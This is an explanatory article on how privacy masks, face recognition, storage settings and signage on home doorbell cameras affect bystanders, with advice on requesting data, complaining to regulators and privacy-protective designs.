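A privacy mask, which Ring, Blink and Arlo call a privacy zone, blocks out part of the picture, but an activity zone does not. According to Google's *Set up and use Activity Zones*, activity zones "don't change what your camera detects", and the camera still streams and stores its whole view. A passer-by outside the zone therefore can't be sure that the software will ignore their face. When a Nest owner, Bultortue, asked in *Masquage de zone/Privacy zones* how to black out areas, Google's community specialist replied with instructions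 for an activity zone, which suggests that Nest cameras have no true mask.

Ring allows two privacy masks per device and leaves the masked areas out of live and recorded video. Movement behind a mask can still start a recording, and if someone knocks the camera, the mask no longer covers the right place. Blink also allows two, and its *How to set up Privacy Zones* says that the camera won't record those areas. Arlo's *Privacy Zones FAQ* says that the company excludes masked areas from recordings, monitoring and smart notifications. Of the three companies, Arlo comes closest to promising that its software ignores faces in masked areas.

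Ring's and Blink's pages on privacy masks don't mention face recognition. Ring compares faces on its servers, so a mask that the camera applies before uploading the video should hide the face from the recognition software too. If Ring adds the mask after the upload, the software could measure the face first.

An owner can test whether the mask stops recognition with the help of a resident who is already in the library. The resident stands in the masked area, within recognition range, while someone else walks up the path to start a recording. If the app names the resident, the mask doesn't stop recognition. If it doesn't, the owner should repeat the test without the mask, because the resident may have been badly lit. Even then, the test can't rule out that the software made a faceprint and didn't use it.

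### Sound, storage, notices and names

In a letter to camera owners, the ICO says they should not record sound unless they can clearly justify it with robust evidence, which few households could do. Ring owners need a compatible subscription to turn sound off, and they can still switch it on for a single conversation with a visitor.

Owners who keep face recognition for a particular purpose should limit it to the camera that serves that purpose. Ring's master switch turns recognition on for every camera, so owners need to check the device list straight after using it. Google Nest cameras in the same home share one face library, so a cleaner the owner has named on the kitchen camera will also be recognisable at the front door if recognition is on there.

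Shorter video storage leaves less footage for anyone to search, leak or demand. The Dutch police guideline for privately owned cameras registered with them is 28 days. One in three private owners whose registered cameras film the street keep footage for longer, according to DutchNews.nl (2026). An owner with a short storage period should save the relevant clip as soon as something happens. Shortening video storage does not affect Ring's face library.

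A sign should say that the camera recognises faces, not only that CCTV is in use. People should be able to read it before they come within recognition range, which for a 2K or 4K Ring camera means more than 4 metres from the lens. A parcel box beside the sign would let couriers deliver without coming any closer.

By the time an owner asks people for permission to name them, the camera has already made their first faceprint, but they can still refuse or object to the label. Google advises owners who use familiar face alerts to get consent from visitors, including those they don't want to name. If a nanny refuses, the owner should turn recognition off on every camera she passes.

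Weekly deletion matters most for regular visitors whom the owner hasn't named. If a courier comes every Wednesday and the owner deletes the unnamed profiles that evening, the courier's faceprint is stored for only a few hours each week, and the software presumably can't group the visits into a history.

### A terraced house before and after

A terraced house with a 2K Ring doorbell might have its front door 1.5 metres back from a pavement 2 metres wide, and 13 metres from the door opposite. The doorbell can recognise faces up to about 4 metres away, so the whole width of the near pavement is within range. The neighbour opposite appears in the recordings but is much too far away to be recognised.

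The owner can't mask the pavement, because callers stand in front of it and the mask would black out most of them too. Masking the door opposite hides almost nothing else. At that distance, the mask for a door 2 metres high and 1 metre wide would hide a patch of only about 15 by 8 centimetres on a visitor standing 1 metre from the lens.

The owner mainly wants face recognition to tell her when the children are home. She turns it off on the doorbell and enables it on a 1080p camera in the hall, 3 metres from the front door. That camera can recognise faces up to about 2 metres away, so it should identify people who have come in but not a courier on the step. She also angles the doorbell away from next door, draws an activity zone around the step, turns off sound recording and puts up a notice. The clip counts in this example are invented.

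| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People on the near pavement | In the recordings, and the software can measure their faces | In fewer recordings, with no new faceprints |
| The door opposite | Visible in the recordings | Blacked out |
| Conversations outside | Recorded | Not recorded |
| Doorbell clips per day | 60 | 20 |
| Video storage | 60 days | 14 days |
| Doorbell clips stored at any time | 3,600 | 280 |
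| Named alerts for the children | At the door | In the hall |

The mask helps the neighbour opposite, and turning off recognition helps everyone who uses the pavement. The household loses named alerts for callers who don't come in, and it now has a camera indoors. Everyone who lives there should agree to that camera, and guests need to know about it. The doorbell still records part of the street, so data protection law continues to apply.

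None of these changes is visible from across the road. *The Smart Doorbell Check*, from AMS Institute, a research institute in Amsterdam, suggests that owners go through the settings with their neighbours. The neighbours confirm that the camera isn't aimed at their property, that the privacy settings hide passers-by, that it records only the owner's home and garden, and that they are satisfied with the result. The owner then gets a sticker to put beside the camera. The terraced house would fail the check because part of the pavement is still in view. A house with recognition switched on could pass, because none of the four points covers recognition.

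In a survey reported by the AMS Institute, 75% of residents wanted to hear about a nearby camera before it was installed, but only 3% of owners had raised the subject beforehand. The survey also found that 90% of the doorbells filmed public space or neighbouring gardens and that 84% of owners had no sign.

### How a bystander can find out whether recognition is on

The simplest way for a visitor to find out whether a camera uses face recognition is to ask the owner to open the app. On a Ring system, the Familiar Faces page shows which cameras have recognition switched on, and the library shows whether the visitor has a profile.

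A visitor can also ring the bell and ask to see the alert. An alert that reads "New Face at Front Door" means recognition is on. A plain "Person" alert doesn't prove recognition is off, because the face may have been in shadow. If the owner has no subscription or uses Ring's end-to-end encryption, the camera can't recognise faces through Familiar Faces.

The ICO provides a template letter for people who would rather write. It asks why the owner uses the camera, what it records, whether it has filters or masks and whether the owner could move it. The letter doesn't ask about recognition, so a bystander should add some questions:

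- Is face recognition on, and on which cameras?
- Is there a profile of me, and what name or label does it have?
- Who else can see the label or search for my visits?
- Have you shared any recordings of me?
- Will you turn recognition off on the cameras I have to pass?

The ICO also suggests that bystanders ask to see the camera's view, which may be less intrusive than they expect, and explain what change would resolve their concern.

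### Asking for a copy or deletion

A request is easier to answer if it gives the date, the approximate time and what the person was wearing. UK law usually allows a month for a reply, but the video may expire within that time, so an owner who receives a request should save the clip immediately, before deciding how to answer.

The copy should include the profile as well as the video. A Ring owner can filter the history by person and take screenshots of the visits, the label and the pictures used for recognition. Ring's help page doesn't describe a way to export the faceprint.

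Someone who wants their data deleted should ask the owner to remove the profile, the recordings and any shared copies, and to turn recognition off on that camera. If recognition stays on, a Ring camera will create a new profile at the person's next visit. On a Google account with more than one home, deleting a face removes it only from the selected home, so a carer who works at both of a family's houses needs to ask about each.

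UK law also gives people a right to object to being recorded. According to the ICO, an owner who continues after an objection should have a very strong reason, such as preventing crime. Preventing crime is a more convincing reason for filming the doorstep than for making a faceprint of a courier.

Amazon refers bystanders to the owner, but writing to the company may still be worthwhile, especially where the law might make it jointly responsible. The letter should give the address and the time of the visit, so that the company could look for the profile in one household's library without searching all of them for the face. A newer Nest camera stores the face data itself, so the owner is the person to ask.

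### Where to complain

A regulator may not be able to do what a bystander wants. The ICO can't act on a complaint about a camera that records only its owner's property, according to its *Complaints about home CCTV systems*. It therefore couldn't help a courier complain about an owner whose software measured the courier's face on a long private drive. In Ireland, the Data Protection Commission will write to the owner to explain the rules, but it can't order a private individual to take a camera down.

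DutchNews.nl reports that the Dutch regulator received 550 complaints about doorbell cameras in 2025 and has never issued a fine over one. But the regulator's own breakdown, in Heijungs (2026), *Deurbelcamera's, burenruzie of massasurveillance*, lists 484 complaints about neighbours' cameras in general and 69 specifically about doorbells. According to her slides, little comes of these complaints because they often grow out of quarrels between neighbours and rarely contain enough evidence to judge whether the filming is lawful, and investigating further takes a lot of staff time. Dated photographs of the camera, the owner's written answers and a screenshot of the profile would make a complaint stronger.

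In the United States, a bystander can complain to the state's attorney general, and in some states can sue. A landlord may be able to act faster than any public body, particularly over a camera in a shared hallway. A courier can ask her employer to raise the matter with the household. Anyone who feels harassed or threatened should contact the police.

### Designs that protect bystanders

All of these requests depend on the owner's cooperation. A manufacturer could reduce that dependence by **discarding strangers' faceprints immediately**. A stranger's visits would then leave no history, and owners would have to add friends from photographs, as Apple's system already allows. The EDPB's objection to measuring people without consent would still apply, and if the software mistook a stranger for the owner's aunt, it could save the stranger's picture in the aunt's profile. Bystanders would also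 have to trust that the company had deleted the data.

**Matching faces on a device in the home**, as Apple and Frigate do, can limit what the company learns, but it doesn't protect bystanders from the owner, who can still search for the courier by name.

**Blurring only unknown people** would require the software to make their faceprints first. It could avoid this by blurring every face it detects, but then the owner would lose a burglar's face too, unless the system kept a locked original. Blurring also has to work in nearly every frame. If the software found a face in 95% of frames, a ten-second clip at 15 frames a second would still show it unblurred in seven or eight of them. Even with the face blurred, clothes, voice and the time of day could identify a regular courier. Researchers have proposed blurring bystanders' faces, but *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* found that manufacturers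 might not be using such techniques.

A passer-by could in theory carry **an opt-out signal**, such as a badge or a phone, to stop cameras measuring their face. The camera would have to detect the signal before measuring the face and work out which person in view was carrying it. A phone that broadcast the same code at every door would create a new way to track its owner. Burglars could opt out too. A central list of faces to ignore would be worse, because every camera would have to measure each face to check it against the list.

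Dutch designers have tried to give visitors control at the door with the Shutterring, a cover for video doorbells. According to openresearch.amsterdam, callers slide it up to ring and become visible for a short time, while a diffuse filter hides the background. Responsible Sensing Lab's *Shuttercam and Shutterring* describes a trial in which the lab fitted shutters to doorbells and interviewed the people who used them, but it gives no results. A closed shutter would protect passers-by from both recording and recognition, but it would also stop the doorbell from showing a thief who never rings. If recognition is on, a courier who lifts the shutter could still have her face measured, though she could knock instead.

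Torp Dideriksen's *Challenging the concept of smart doorbells by designing new interactions* (2022), a thesis from Delft, used three definitions of privacy as starting points for alternative doorbells, and its ideas include a "consent printer". Pels Rijcken and Highberg's *Advisering aan de VNG inzake de gewenste beperking van het gebruik* (2025), a law firm and consultancy's advice for Dutch municipalities, discusses a doorbell that repeatedly asks the visitor for permission, or stops filming after a set time unless the visitor presses a button again. This works better for a friend who stays to chat than for a courier. If each request took five seconds, a driver with 150 stops a day would spend twelve and a half minutes a day responding to them.

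Pels Rijcken and Highberg doubt that Dutch councils could legally require shutters on doorbell cameras, because the GDPR leaves little room for local privacy rules. They suggest councils could instead give away shutters or information stickers for the most common models. Take-up may be low, since 44% of owners in the AMS Institute's figures said they would do nothing to adjust their doorbell.
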